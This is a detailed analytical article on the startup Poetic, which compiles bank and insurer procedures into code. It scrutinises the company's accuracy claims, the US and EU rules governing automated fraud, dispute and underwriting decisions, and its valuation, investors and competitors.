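| Fraud decisions | 99%+ quality (SoFi) | 99% quality (SoFi) | 100% accuracy |
| Insurance process at AIG | 99%+ accuracy | 99%+ quality | 99%+ quality |
| Following every step | 100% (SoFi) | 100% ("a top bank") | – |
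| Savings | "Double-digit millions" | – | $200 million a year at one firm |

The 100% accuracy figure for fraud is probably a mistake. Poetic's website lists 99% for fraud right beside 100% for following every step of identity checks at an unnamed bank, and the two would be easy to confuse. Poetic may also have claimed 100% for fraud on its website on launch day and corrected it within three days. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter that seems to have relied on The Next Web's article, gave the figure as 99%-plus.

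The AIG result changed more subtly. Zaffino spoke of "quality outcomes", but the press release used the word "accuracy", and Wagner told theCUBE that Zaffino had talked about "over 99% accuracy". When she quoted him in her essay, she left out the part about process reengineering. Quality and accuracy can be very different numbers, as the next part explains.

Published figures for the savings differ widely. Poetic's press release puts them at double-digit millions of dollars for its Fortune 500 customers, while The Next Web reported $200 million a year from fraud detection at a single Fortune 500 firm. The smaller figure may be what customers have saved so far and the larger one a forecast, or the larger one may include fraud that the software prevented. SoFi and Chime are too small for the Fortune 500, so the firm is either AIG or a customer that Poetic hasn't named.

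The smaller figure is much easier to believe. If software saved $20 of staff time on each of 500,000 cases, the total would be $10 million. To save $200 million on staff who cost $100,000 a year each, a firm would have to do without 2,000 of them. A saving that large is more likely to come from reducing fraud losses, in which case readers would want to know how the firm estimated the fraud it prevented.

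Wagner also claims in the press release that 100% of Poetic's pilots have gone into production. She doesn't say how many pilots there were, and the number could be small. The claim is still some evidence that Poetic works, because customers can see their own results, and SoFi and AIG both liked theirs enough for a top executive to praise Poetic by name.

### Quality, adherence, accuracy and outcome

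The locked account shows how the software can do well on some of the four measures and badly on others. It could check everything on its list, write clear notes and still keep the account locked because the customer logged in from a new phone in an unfamiliar city, even though she really was paying her rent.

Process adherence is the share of cases in which the software or the employee followed every prescribed step, whether or not the decision was right. Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that were right. This case passes on process adherence but fails on decision accuracy. The outcome is what happened in the world, which in this case was that she paid late and her landlord charged her a fee.

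A quality score is the vaguest of the four. In many offices, a reviewer grades finished cases against a checklist that covers the records, the notes, the letter to the customer and the decision. If the decision was the only error, this case might score 19 out of 20, or 95%, in one office and fail outright in another. Poetic hasn't published its checklist or said which method its customers use.

Accuracy can look very different depending on whether it is counted by item or by case. If each case has 20 items and the software gets 99% of all items right, with mistakes falling at random, only about 82% of cases will have no mistakes. A company could honestly report the same work as 99% of items correct or 82% of cases correct.

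Poetic's 100% for process adherence is its least surprising result, since compiled code runs the steps in its program every time. If the document behind the code leaves out an important check, the software will still score 100%, because the score covers only the prescribed steps. Adherence is still useful, because people skip steps when they're tired or busy, and a bank may have to prove that it carried out each one.

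### A 99% that catches nobody

Decision accuracy can also mislead when fraud is rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases are fraud, a program that clears every case is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

Now take a program that does look. It catches 90 of the 100 frauds and wrongly locks the accounts of 90 honest customers. It misses 10 frauds, so it also makes 100 mistakes:

| | Clears everybody | Investigates |
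|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest customers locked out | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Fraud losses at $2,000 each | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The two programs are equally accurate, but nobody would buy the first. A bank needs to know the share of frauds that the software catches and the share of honest customers that it locks out. Poetic has published neither figure for SoFi.

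This trap is less serious for cases that have already triggered an alert. If 30% of SoFi's alerts were real fraud, a program that cleared every alert would be only 70% accurate, so a score of 99% would mean the program was very good at telling fraud from false alarms. The trap is much worse for transaction monitoring, which Poetic also automates, because nearly all of a bank's transactions are innocent.

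### How many cases someone has to check

Wagner told theCUBE that customers can measure most of the software's accuracy before it goes into production. She's right, and the amount of checking isn't enormous. Suppose a customer picks cases at random and experts find no mistakes in any of them. If the software were really wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* cases would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

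```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05   when   n ≥ 299
```

About 300 reviews that find no mistakes are enough to support a claim of at least 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. If the experts find one mistake, they need about 470 reviews in total. To support 99.9%, they need about 3,000 with no mistakes. If each review takes an hour, 300 would take two experts about a month, which fits into SoFi's five weeks.

The competing figures on fraud could also come from the same test. A system that makes no mistakes on 300 cases scores 100%, but that result supports only a claim of 99% accuracy. No sample, however large, can establish 100% accuracy on unchecked cases.

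The cases experts review have to be random. If they review only the ones customers complain about, they'll see too many wrongly locked accounts and hardly any thieves, since a thief whose account the bank has just unlocked won't complain. But a random sample contains few unusual cases. If one dispute in a hundred involves a bankrupt shop, 300 reviews will include about three. The software could get all three wrong and still look 99% accurate overall, so a careful bank would review extra cases of the rare kinds.

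It is also hard to tell similar systems apart with a small sample. Forge's old advertisement claimed "98%+" quality, and Poetic now claims 99%. Going from 98% to 99% would halve the number of mistakes, but in 300 reviews that means about three mistakes instead of six, a difference that luck could easily hide.

### What the last 1% costs

If 1% of Chime's 500,000 disputes were decided wrongly, there would be 5,000 mistakes. This rate is only illustrative, since Poetic doesn't claim 99% accuracy for Chime. At $40 per dispute, $200,000 would go to the wrong party. If the software also saved $10 of staff time per dispute, it would save $5 million. A bank that considered only the money would readily accept that trade, but the 5,000 customers or shops that wrongly lost their disputes might not.

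Wrongly unlocking an account could let a thief take someone's savings, and wrongly keeping one locked could leave a person unable to buy food. An accuracy of 99% is plenty for small disputes but may not be enough for locked accounts.

One of TBPN's hosts recalled Wagner telling him that, for some customers, a system with 98.5% accuracy would do more harm than good because it would create hundreds or thousands of hours of problems. The arithmetic supports her. With 500,000 cases, 98.5% accuracy would leave 7,500 mistakes, which would take 2,500 hours to fix at 20 minutes each. At 99%, there would still be 5,000 mistakes, which would take nearly 1,700 hours. If 98.5% is harmful, 99% must be close to harmful too. Forge was advertising "98%+" while its software was already running its customers' critical processes, though the true figure may have been higher than 98%.

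Long processes make high accuracy harder to reach. If a case has 30 steps and one wrong step ruins it, each step has to be right about 99.97% of the time for 99% of cases to come out right:

| Accuracy of each step | Cases with all 30 steps right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |
| 99.97% | 99% |

This is the best argument for Poetic's design. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would still get a quarter of the cases wrong. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. A good agent often catches and fixes its earlier mistakes, so its real results can be much better than the figures in the table.

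Code breaks the assumption in another way, because a mistake in it affects the same kind of case every time. A system that is 99% accurate overall could be wrong about every customer with a replaced card.

### Are people any better?

Poetic's supporters claim that it is more accurate than people. Kleiner Perkins reports that a major insurer, presumably AIG, saw the software carry out a demanding process more accurately than the insurer's own staff. In the press release, the partner who led the investment makes a broader claim, that Poetic's accuracy is beyond "what human teams can deliver". Neither statement includes an accuracy figure for human workers.

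Wagner does give a figure for people, 99%, in her story about the fraud agent that scored about 50%. If that's typical, Poetic's 99% makes it about as accurate as the staff it replaces, rather than superhuman. That would still be valuable, since software doesn't take days to unlock an account. Both accounts could be true if the insurer's staff were well below 99%, but then Wagner's figure wouldn't apply to people in general.

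It's also difficult to show that software is better than people when people grade it. Suppose the experts who review the cases are wrong 1% of the time. A perfect system would score 99%, because it would disagree with them in those cases, and a system that made mistakes in another 1% would score about 98%. To measure accuracy above 99%, a bank needs two experts to review each case separately and a third to settle their disagreements. It should also mix in cases that employees handled, without telling the reviewers which are which, to get the missing accuracy figure for employees.

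### The fraud agent at 50%

Wagner uses her story to argue that agents can't do this sort of work. In the same essay, she calls 80% accuracy "0% usable" for fraud and underwriting decisions, and she told TBPN that a chief executive had said much the same about underwriting. She doesn't explain what the 50% measured, and it could mean at least two things.

The 50% for the agent and the 99% for people may not be the same measure. If the agent got half of all its decisions wrong, it did no better than a coin toss, and where fraud is rare, it did far worse than a program that cleared everybody. But people who work on fraud often measure how many of the cases a system flags turn out to be real. The program described earlier, which caught 90 frauds and locked out 90 honest customers, would score 50% on that measure, although 99% of its decisions were right.

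In published tests, agents with good instructions scored higher than 50%, which suggests that figure is too low for what agents can do. An inexpensive model scored between 70% and 93% in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, depending on how it received the procedures, and agents using small models scored 87% in Ming and colleagues' smartphone tests. Stronger models would probably do better. But none of these scores reaches 99%, so Wagner is right that a bank shouldn't leave its fraud decisions to agents like these without supervision.

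Compiled code comes closer to Poetic's claims. Ming and colleagues' programs scored almost exactly 99%, though only on simple tasks that had compiled successfully. Messy documents are harder, and Trooskens and colleagues reached 80% on scanned invoices. Brokers' submissions to AIG may be just as messy, so if Poetic really reaches 99% there, that is a considerable achievement. It may depend on better models, cleaner documents or employees checking doubtful fields.

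The agent in Wagner's story may also have failed because it had too little information about the process, a problem that isn't specific to agents. She estimates that a company's manual can cover as little as 20% of a process. An agent that had only the manual would get many cases wrong, and so would code compiled from it. A customer's best experts spend weeks correcting Poetic's software before anyone measures its 99% accuracy.

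A fair test would give an agent the same finished document that Poetic's code comes from, run the agent and the code on the same few thousand cases, and count the frauds each missed and the honest customers each locked out. Poetic could easily run this test, since it has the documents and its customers have the cases. If the agent scored 98%, most of Poetic's advantage would come from what it had learned from the experts, whereas a score of 75% would give Wagner good evidence that turning the procedure into code improves accuracy.

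## What regulators require of automated fraud, dispute and underwriting decisions

If Poetic's software wrongly refuses a refund, the law holds the bank responsible. Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and other electronic transfers, puts its duties on the "financial institution", whoever does the work. Poetic hasn't published its contract terms. A contract might let the bank recover the cost of a mistake from Poetic, but it wouldn't transfer the duty. Some banks already pay outside firms to investigate disputes, and the Minneapolis Fed's *Managing the Regulation E Error Resolution Process* advises them to monitor those firms.

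Poetic's design suits duties to take set steps by set dates. It helps much less when the law requires a decision to be reasonable or fair.

### Deadlines for a disputed payment

The customer with the disputed $40 has 60 days to report it, counted from the day the bank sent the statement that first showed the payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the bank's deadlines in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*:

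| What the bank must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Start investigating | Promptly, even if the customer only phoned |
| Decide | 10 business days, or 20 for a new account |
| Decide, if it has provisionally returned the money | 45 days, or 90 for most debit-card purchases |
| Correct an error | 1 business day after deciding |
| Report the result | 3 business days after finishing |

Credit cards come under another rule, Regulation Z, which allows up to two billing cycles and never more than 90 days.

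Code is very good at counting business days if it starts from the right event. The ten-step program for the $40 dispute counts from the payment when it should count from the statement. It sends late claims to a specialist, who might catch the mistake.

A bank can also owe a customer money on a late claim. In *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Sonbuchner (2025), a Federal Reserve examiner, describes a customer who loses his card on 1 January and reports it on 30 April, after thieves have spent $1,800. He has missed the deadline, but the bank still owes him $500. Examiners have found banks that didn't know this, and a program that refused every late claim would make the same mistake.

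The bank's quick refund for claims under $50 is legal, because the official commentary lets a bank correct an account without investigating. Before refusing a claim, though, the bank must investigate reasonably, and if the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank must prove that she did or refund her. So when the program sends an unclear case to a specialist, the specialist must refund the customer unless the specialist finds proof that she authorised the payment.

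The law doesn't set fixed steps for a reasonable investigation. For some transfers, the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* suggests checking the account's history, how far the payee is from where the customer lives and usually shops, and any other information that would help resolve the claim. A programmer can't write code for that last item, so the program needs a way to hand off cases where other information might matter.

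If the bank refuses, it must explain its findings in writing and tell the customer that she can ask for the documents it relied on. Poetic's log should make this much easier, since it records which documents the code used. A standard letter without findings would still break the rule.

### What Block got wrong

In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to pay up to $120 million to customers and a $55 million penalty. Block agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

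According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Block refused to investigate claims that arrived more than 60 days after the payment, when it should have counted the 60 days from the statement. It sometimes refused refunds only because the payment came from a "known device", or because the customer had paid the same recipient before. Neither fact proves that the customer made the payment. A thief may be using the customer's stolen phone, for example. Block also failed to return money provisionally on at least 153,866 card claims that it took longer than 10 business days to investigate.

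Poetic's software would probably have prevented the missing credits, because code can return the money on the tenth business day without anyone having to remember.

It isn't clear from the order whether staff or software applied the known-device rule, but the rule would be very easy to compile into code. The code would then apply it every time, score 100% on process adherence, and log each unlawful refusal.

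Poetic's method of learning might not have caught this either. The CFPB found that the people who originally designed Block's procedures had no experience with Regulation E, and a system that learned from them would have copied their mistakes. A compliance lawyer could spot such a rule by reading the English document before launch, but the experts who correct Poetic's results may know far more about fraud than about the law.

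### Reporting suspicious transactions

Banks must also watch for money laundering. The eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain kinds of wrongdoing. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. It must keep the report and supporting documents for five years.

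Code can gather the records and track the deadline, but it can also make mistakes about which transactions to add together. Suppose a customer receives six transfers of $900 and sends each one abroad the same day. Each transfer is well below the $5,000 reporting threshold, but together they total $5,400. A program that checked them one at a time would not report them.

One ground for reporting is that a transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. Fixed code is poorly suited to judging whether an explanation is reasonable, but a language model could draft that judgement for an investigator.

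Neither the bank nor its agents may disclose the report or reveal that it exists, and Poetic's engineers would presumably count as agents while they work at the bank. The software that writes letters to customers mustn't mention a SAR. Support staff who can read a case's log shouldn't be able to see that the bank filed one, because they might accidentally tell a customer.

The rules for banks' wider anti-money-laundering programmes may soon change. In April FinCEN (2026), the Treasury agency that oversees them, proposed judging programmes by their effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance". The proposal encourages the use of AI, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, and would take effect 12 months after a final rule. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering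 Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme rules as proposals in late October.

This change would have mixed effects for Poetic. Its 100% process adherence would matter less if examiners cared more about how much crime a bank caught. Regulators would also concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, and a mistake in compiled code is almost always systemic because the code repeats it in every similar case.

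### Is Poetic's code a "model"?

American banks have long followed guidance on the models they use, such as formulas that predict who will repay a loan. The main document, SR 11-7, dated from 2011. On 17 April 2026 federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

Poetic largely falls outside the new guidance. The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and most of the $40 program is software of this kind. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so the guidance does not apply to the language model that writes the code and reads the customer's message.

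Some of Poetic's work might still count as a model. If a bank chose its $50 limit by statistically modelling past losses, the rule would have a theory behind it. A conventional fraud score that triggers an investigation is also a model, even if plain code handles every later step.

Being outside the guidance has limited effect. The guidance isn't binding, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, confirms that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative tools remain subject to general risk-management expectations.

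A sensible bank would follow the guidance's advice on suppliers anyway, which is to understand how a supplier's model works, validate it and keep checking its results, even if the supplier won't hand over the code. Poetic's customers can read the English document, but Poetic hasn't said whether they can inspect the code. Without the code, a bank could test what the software does but couldn't check the translation from English to code line by line.

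Supervisors have been paying more attention to AI this year. In April, federal regulators said they planned to ask banks for information about it, a step that imposes no new rules, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State attorneys general also want Congress to act, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. A bank that buys Poetic's software now should therefore expect questions about it, although the federal guidance doesn't cover how to answer them.

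### Underwriting and the states

A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons. If fixed code made the decision, the lender can get them from its log, but if a language model evaluated part of the application, the lender needs a reliable reason from that step too.

American states regulate insurance, and in December 2023 their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on AI. About half the states have since issued it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, check their suppliers and seek audit rights in supplier contracts. Their decisions must comply with existing insurance law whatever tool they use. Monitaur, which sells software for governing AI, writes that the NAIC has also tested questions for examiners to ask insurers, with a nationwide rollout due in November 2026.

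New York's insurance regulator set out more detailed expectations in a circular letter in July 2024. Before using AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing, an insurer should test whether the results disproportionately harm a protected group, such as people of one race. If they do, the insurer needs a legitimate reason and has to look for a less discriminatory alternative. It can't rely only on a supplier's assurance that the product doesn't discriminate.

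AIG would have a lot to do under that letter if it ever let Poetic's software decide whom to insure. Preparing quotes for an underwriter is less sensitive, especially when the customer is a restaurant chain rather than a person.

A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. Its detailed governance rules first applied to life insurance and have also covered health and private car insurance since October 2025.

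The second set takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. These include decisions on lending and insurance, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

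The Colorado law's definition, as quoted in Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output". Poetic's compiled code does that just as an AI agent does, so a lender couldn't avoid the law by arguing that no AI was running when the software refused a loan. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. But Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the law also addresses the civil liability of both developers and the companies that use their systems, so Poetic could share some of the responsibility.

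### Europe

The European Union's AI Act treats two financial uses of AI as high-risk: judging whether a person is creditworthy, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so using AI to lock a suspicious account wouldn't normally be high-risk. Using it to insure a restaurant wouldn't normally be high-risk either.

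High-risk systems will need safeguards including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing these duties took effect on 27 July. They will apply to credit and insurance from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

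It is unclear whether Poetic's finished code would count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that follows rules defined solely by people. At Poetic, an AI drafts the rules and translates them into code, and people correct them. A European bank would be unwise to rely on the exclusion before a regulator or court has considered such a case.

Under existing European data-protection law, people can generally contest a significant decision that software made alone, whether or not the software uses AI, and have a human review it.

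### A customer locked out of her account

In the earlier example, a customer buys a new phone, travels to another city and sends $900 to a new landlord. Her bank's software might lock her account on a Friday morning, and she might complain that she can't buy groceries.

Regulation E's deadlines don't cover the lock, because she isn't disputing a payment. But federal law bans practices as unfair if they cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The CFPB found that Block's poor customer service met this test, partly because it cut people off from their money and left them unable to pay bills. Block didn't always tell customers about a lock. It gave those with frozen accounts only a generic reason and often took weeks to restore access after a successful appeal. Many people whose accounts it had frozen for 14 days or more were due compensation.

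The bank should therefore be able to show why it locked this account, when it told her, how she could challenge the decision, and how quickly somebody dealt with her reply. Compiled code might leave a log like this invented one:

```
09:02:11  alert: first login from this phone
09:02:12  login city differs from home city
09:02:13  payment: $900, first-time recipient
09:02:14  links to known fraud: none
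09:02:14  rule 12, version 31: new phone + new city
          + first-time recipient over $500 -> LOCK
09:02:15  message sent: "unusual activity"
```

The log is excellent evidence of what happened, better than most investigators' notes. It also has a weakness, because "unusual activity" is about as generic as Block's explanations. The bank has some reason to be vague, since thieves could use a full explanation to avoid the lock.

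The log doesn't show whether the facts were right. For example, the phone might be her old one with the app reinstalled. The log also doesn't show why the limit is $500 or, if AI wrote version 31 overnight as a repair, whether anybody approved it.

The log also can't show whether rule 12 is fair. The rule might lock 2,000 accounts in a year, of which only 500 were under attack. Of the 1,500 honest customers locked out, 600 might be recent immigrants, even though that group makes up only 5% of the bank's customers. Recent immigrants are more likely than most people to have a new phone and a new landlord. All 1,500 logs would look just like hers, with every step followed correctly.

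To find the pattern, the bank would have to combine the logs with customer information that the code never used and the bank may not hold. Someone would then have to decide whether stopping 500 thefts justified the harm, and whether a different rule could stop nearly as many. Poetic's system would help, because logs in a consistent format are easy to analyse and the bank could backtest a $1,000 limit. But the bank has to choose to do this analysis, and a lawyer has to judge whether the results are acceptable.

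### What the security badges cover

Poetic says that its customers' data stays in their own environment and that it processes data "in-transit with zero data retention, including for AI". Both can be true only if "stays" refers to storage, since data in transit has to pass through servers. Poetic doesn't specify whose servers these are or which model provider receives the text.

Keeping no data reduces what a thief could steal from Poetic, but it leaves all the record-keeping to the bank. Companies must keep evidence of compliance with Regulation E for at least two years, which Block failed to do, and SAR records for five. Poetic says its audit logs are immutable and stored in the customer's system. That is the right place for them, as long as the bank also saves old versions of the code and the documents each decision relied on.

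Poetic describes itself as "SOC 2 Type II and PCI DSS certified, HIPAA and GDPR compliant". PCI DSS is the card industry's security standard, HIPAA is America's health-privacy law, and GDPR is Europe's data-protection law. The claim of compliance with the two laws is Poetic's own, and no government agency issues a HIPAA certificate.

SOC 2 is strictly a report, not a certificate. In it, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, such as who can log in to its systems and how it approves changes to software. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely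 and accurately. Poetic's website doesn't list which of these its report includes.

A bank should ask for the full report, because it describes any controls that failed and those that customers must operate themselves. Even if the report covers processing integrity, the accountant tests Poetic's controls, not the bank's rules. A report with no exceptions would be good evidence that strangers can't easily change rule 12, but the accountant wouldn't have considered whether rule 12 should lock this customer's account.

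The Next Web asked whether Poetic's claimed accuracy would hold up with a regulator or an auditor. High accuracy would help, but Regulation E sets no accuracy threshold. Each customer whose claim the bank refuses is entitled to a reasonable investigation, including customers in the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate system would get wrong.

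## The investors, the valuation and the competition

Kleiner Perkins and the other investors have probably seen Poetic's prices, contracts and error rates. Outsiders have little information beyond the $500 million valuation and the eight-figure run rate that Poetic says it reached in 2025.

### What the price implies

An eight-figure run rate could be anything from $10 million to just under $100 million, so the investors paid between 5 and 50 times revenue. The run rate was probably near the low end, since a company with $50 million would have good reason to advertise it. If it was between $10 million and $20 million, the price was 25 to 50 times revenue. However, revenue had probably grown by June, and the investors would have looked at the newer figure.

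Other AI startups have sold shares at higher multiples of revenue. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reached a valuation of $10.2 billion in September 2025 on $73 million of annual recurring revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*. That is about 140 times revenue, but the $73 million seems to exclude Windsurf, a coding company Cognition had just bought. Cognition said the purchase more than doubled its revenue, which would bring the multiple below 70.

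Some startups were valued at about the same level as Poetic with much less to show. OpenAI backed Isara, a nine-month-old startup, at a valuation of $650 million. Isara wants to make large numbers of agents work together, and in one demonstration it used 2,000 of them to forecast the price of gold. Sail Research, which runs AI models for other companies, announced a valuation of $450 million two weeks after Poetic's launch (Lazarus, 2026, *A former Apple engineer thinks AI infrastructure is built for the wrong future*). Sail had opened its service only in March.

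Poetic had large customers and, according to Kleiner Perkins, was profitable, so its price looks reasonable next to these. But the whole market was expensive. *New Venture Funds* (Villena, 2026) cites an estimate that startups worldwide raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025.

For the price to pay off, Poetic's revenue has to grow a lot. Suppose investors want the company to be worth three times as much, $1.5 billion, in five years. The revenue this requires depends on what buyers will then pay for each dollar of it. In this example, which uses invented multiples, they pay $6 if Poetic looks like a software company and $2 if it looks like a consulting firm:

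| | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from $10 million | Yearly growth from $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced like software | $250 million | 90% | 38% |
| Priced like consulting | $750 million | 137% | 72% |

Some AI startups have grown more than 90% annually for a year or two, but few companies of any kind have kept that up for five years.

### Software with engineers attached

Buyers pay more for a software company's revenue because serving another customer costs little. Suppose a bank pays Poetic $2 million a year, and the servers, tokens and support cost $400,000. Poetic keeps 80% of the revenue as gross margin. If four engineers also work at the bank all year, at $250,000 each, the margin falls to 30%.

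Poetic's margin depends heavily on when its engineers leave the bank. If they finish in three months, the margin is about 68% in the first year and 80% afterwards. If the bank's rules and screens change so often that the engineers never leave, the margin stays at 30%, and Poetic is a consulting business with very good tools. Self-repair may be worth more to investors than the saving on tokens, because it could let the engineers leave.

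The need for engineers also limits how fast Poetic can grow. To add 50 such banks in a year, it would need about 50 more engineers if each team stayed for three months, and 200 if the teams never left.

Poetic hasn't published its margins. In June the job board Hotfix Jobs listed seven open roles at the company. Two were forward-deployed, and the others included a platform engineer and a security engineer. But one listing can cover many hires, and Poetic put expanding the forward-deployed team first among its plans for the funding.

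Poetic made a profit in 2025 but may not stay profitable, because it planned to have more than 80 staff by late 2026. At $250,000 each, 80 people would cost $20 million a year, so Poetic would need far more than a $10 million run rate to cover them.

Palantir is an encouraging precedent. Its gross margin eventually reached about 80%, although critics had called it a consulting firm for years because of its on-site engineers.

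### Why OpenAI might have invested

Wagner named Poetic's other main investors in her launch post but left OpenAI out of both the post and her interviews. This may be because OpenAI's stake is small, or because she wants to look neutral. A bank that prefers Anthropic's models could be wary of a supplier with ties to OpenAI. She told theCUBE that Poetic has "deep partnerships with a lot of the labs".

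OpenAI has made many of its startup investments through the OpenAI Startup Fund, which began in 2021. According to Everything Startups' *OpenAI Startup Fund*, the fund's original $175 million came from outside backers, including Microsoft. Sam Altman legally controlled the fund at first, which OpenAI called a temporary arrangement. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund* reports that control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021. By then the fund had more than $325 million in assets, and its investments included the legal-software company Harvey and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

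The fund often leads early rounds, according to the investment firm F4 Fund, but also joins rounds that others lead. In August 2026 the fund closed a second pool of $400 million, and Everything Startups says OpenAI is reportedly the only investor in that pool.

Poetic's press release names OpenAI and not the fund, so it isn't clear which of them invested. If the first fund did, most of the money may have come from Microsoft and other outsiders.

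OpenAI sells tokens and hasn't explained why it backed a company that promises to use fewer of them. Both common interpretations of such investments are guesses about OpenAI's motives.

One view is that OpenAI is building an ecosystem. The Next Web argues that each investment adds to a network of companies that extend OpenAI's technology and depend on it. The Information made a similar argument about early deals by OpenAI's fund, when OpenAI was offering startups perks and early access to its models. OpenAI also promotes itself as a base for other companies' products, saying in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that startups, enterprises and governments are building on its platform.

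The saving on tokens is less of a problem for the ecosystem interpretation than it seems. In the earlier example of a bank's disputes, the compiled system used about a tenth as many tokens in its first year as an agent, so OpenAI would lose most of the token sales if the bank would otherwise have bought an agent. But investigators at most banks currently use few tokens or none, so Poetic is a new source of demand there. The interpretation's weakness is that companies in the fund's portfolio don't have to use OpenAI's models, according to Everything Startups, and Poetic hasn't said whether it does.

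The other interpretation is that OpenAI is hedging. If companies decide that most office work should run as code, OpenAI will sell fewer tokens but will own part of a company that benefits.

The investment is unlikely to be a financial hedge against falling token sales. If OpenAI paid $5 million for 1% of Poetic, and Poetic later became worth $10 billion, the stake would be worth $100 million at most. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts OpenAI's own value at more than 12,000 times that amount, so the stake couldn't make up for a serious fall in sales. A small stake could still give OpenAI useful information, because investors usually hear how a company is doing. The ecosystem interpretation is more convincing, although OpenAI may also just have expected to make money.

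### Kleiner Perkins backs agents too

Kleiner Perkins led Sail's Series A in the same month as Poetic's. Sail's service is designed for agents that work for hours without supervision, a design Wagner argues against for most office work. Aditya Naganath, the partner behind the Sail investment, told Lazarus that the market for running AI models could grow 10-fold or even 100-fold. Another partner, Leigh Marie Braswell, led the investment in Poetic, and the firm's announcement used doubts about token spending as a selling point.

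The two investments conflict less than they seem to. One of Sail's early customers uses it to search for bugs in code, and Wagner agrees that agents should write software. Both startups also promise to lower the cost of AI. Kleiner Perkins can profit from both if agents do the programming and compiled code handles the disputes. It also owns part of Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, so it seems comfortable backing possible rivals.

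Sail could nevertheless weaken Poetic's argument about cost. Its co-founder Neil Movva claims that customers often pay between a third and a tenth of what comparable services charge. If that discount applied to the agent in the earlier example, its yearly cost without caching would fall from $272,000 to between $27,000 and $91,000, compared with $26,000 for the compiled system. The comparison is rough because the example used the price of an Anthropic model that Sail may not be able to offer.

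### The AI companies as competitors

OpenAI, which backs Poetic, also competes with it. In May 2026 OpenAI raised more than $4 billion for The Deployment Company, a business that helps large organisations use OpenAI's models, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI’s New Venture Aims to Accelerate AI Adoption for Enterprises* (2026). OpenAI has majority control, and the 19 investors include the private equity firms TPG, Advent and Bain Capital. They valued the venture at $10 billion before the new money, 20 times Poetic's valuation.

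Anthropic set up a similar joint venture at about the same time. Fortune (2026) puts it at a reported $1.5 billion, which Anthropic hadn't confirmed. The venture gives Anthropic a direct route to the companies that private equity firms own (Fortune, 2026), whereas Poetic has to win its customers one at a time.

Anthropic is also selling directly to Poetic's market. Rework's *Anthropic Shipped 10 Financial Services Agents With Jamie Dimon On Stage* (2026) reports that the company launched ten agents for financial work in May, with JPMorgan's chief executive on stage. Anthropic developed them with banks, asset managers and insurers, according to National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Races OpenAI to Capture the Banking's Services Core* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as moving into compliance, underwriting and fraud operations,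 which are Poetic's main lines of work.

The most direct threat may come from FIS, which supplies software to thousands of financial institutions. In Anthropic's *Claude for financial services*, FIS says it is building an agent with Anthropic that shortens money-laundering investigations from days to minutes. It plans to build agents for fraud prevention and credit decisions next. A mid-sized bank that already buys from FIS could add these agents without having outside engineers work in its offices.

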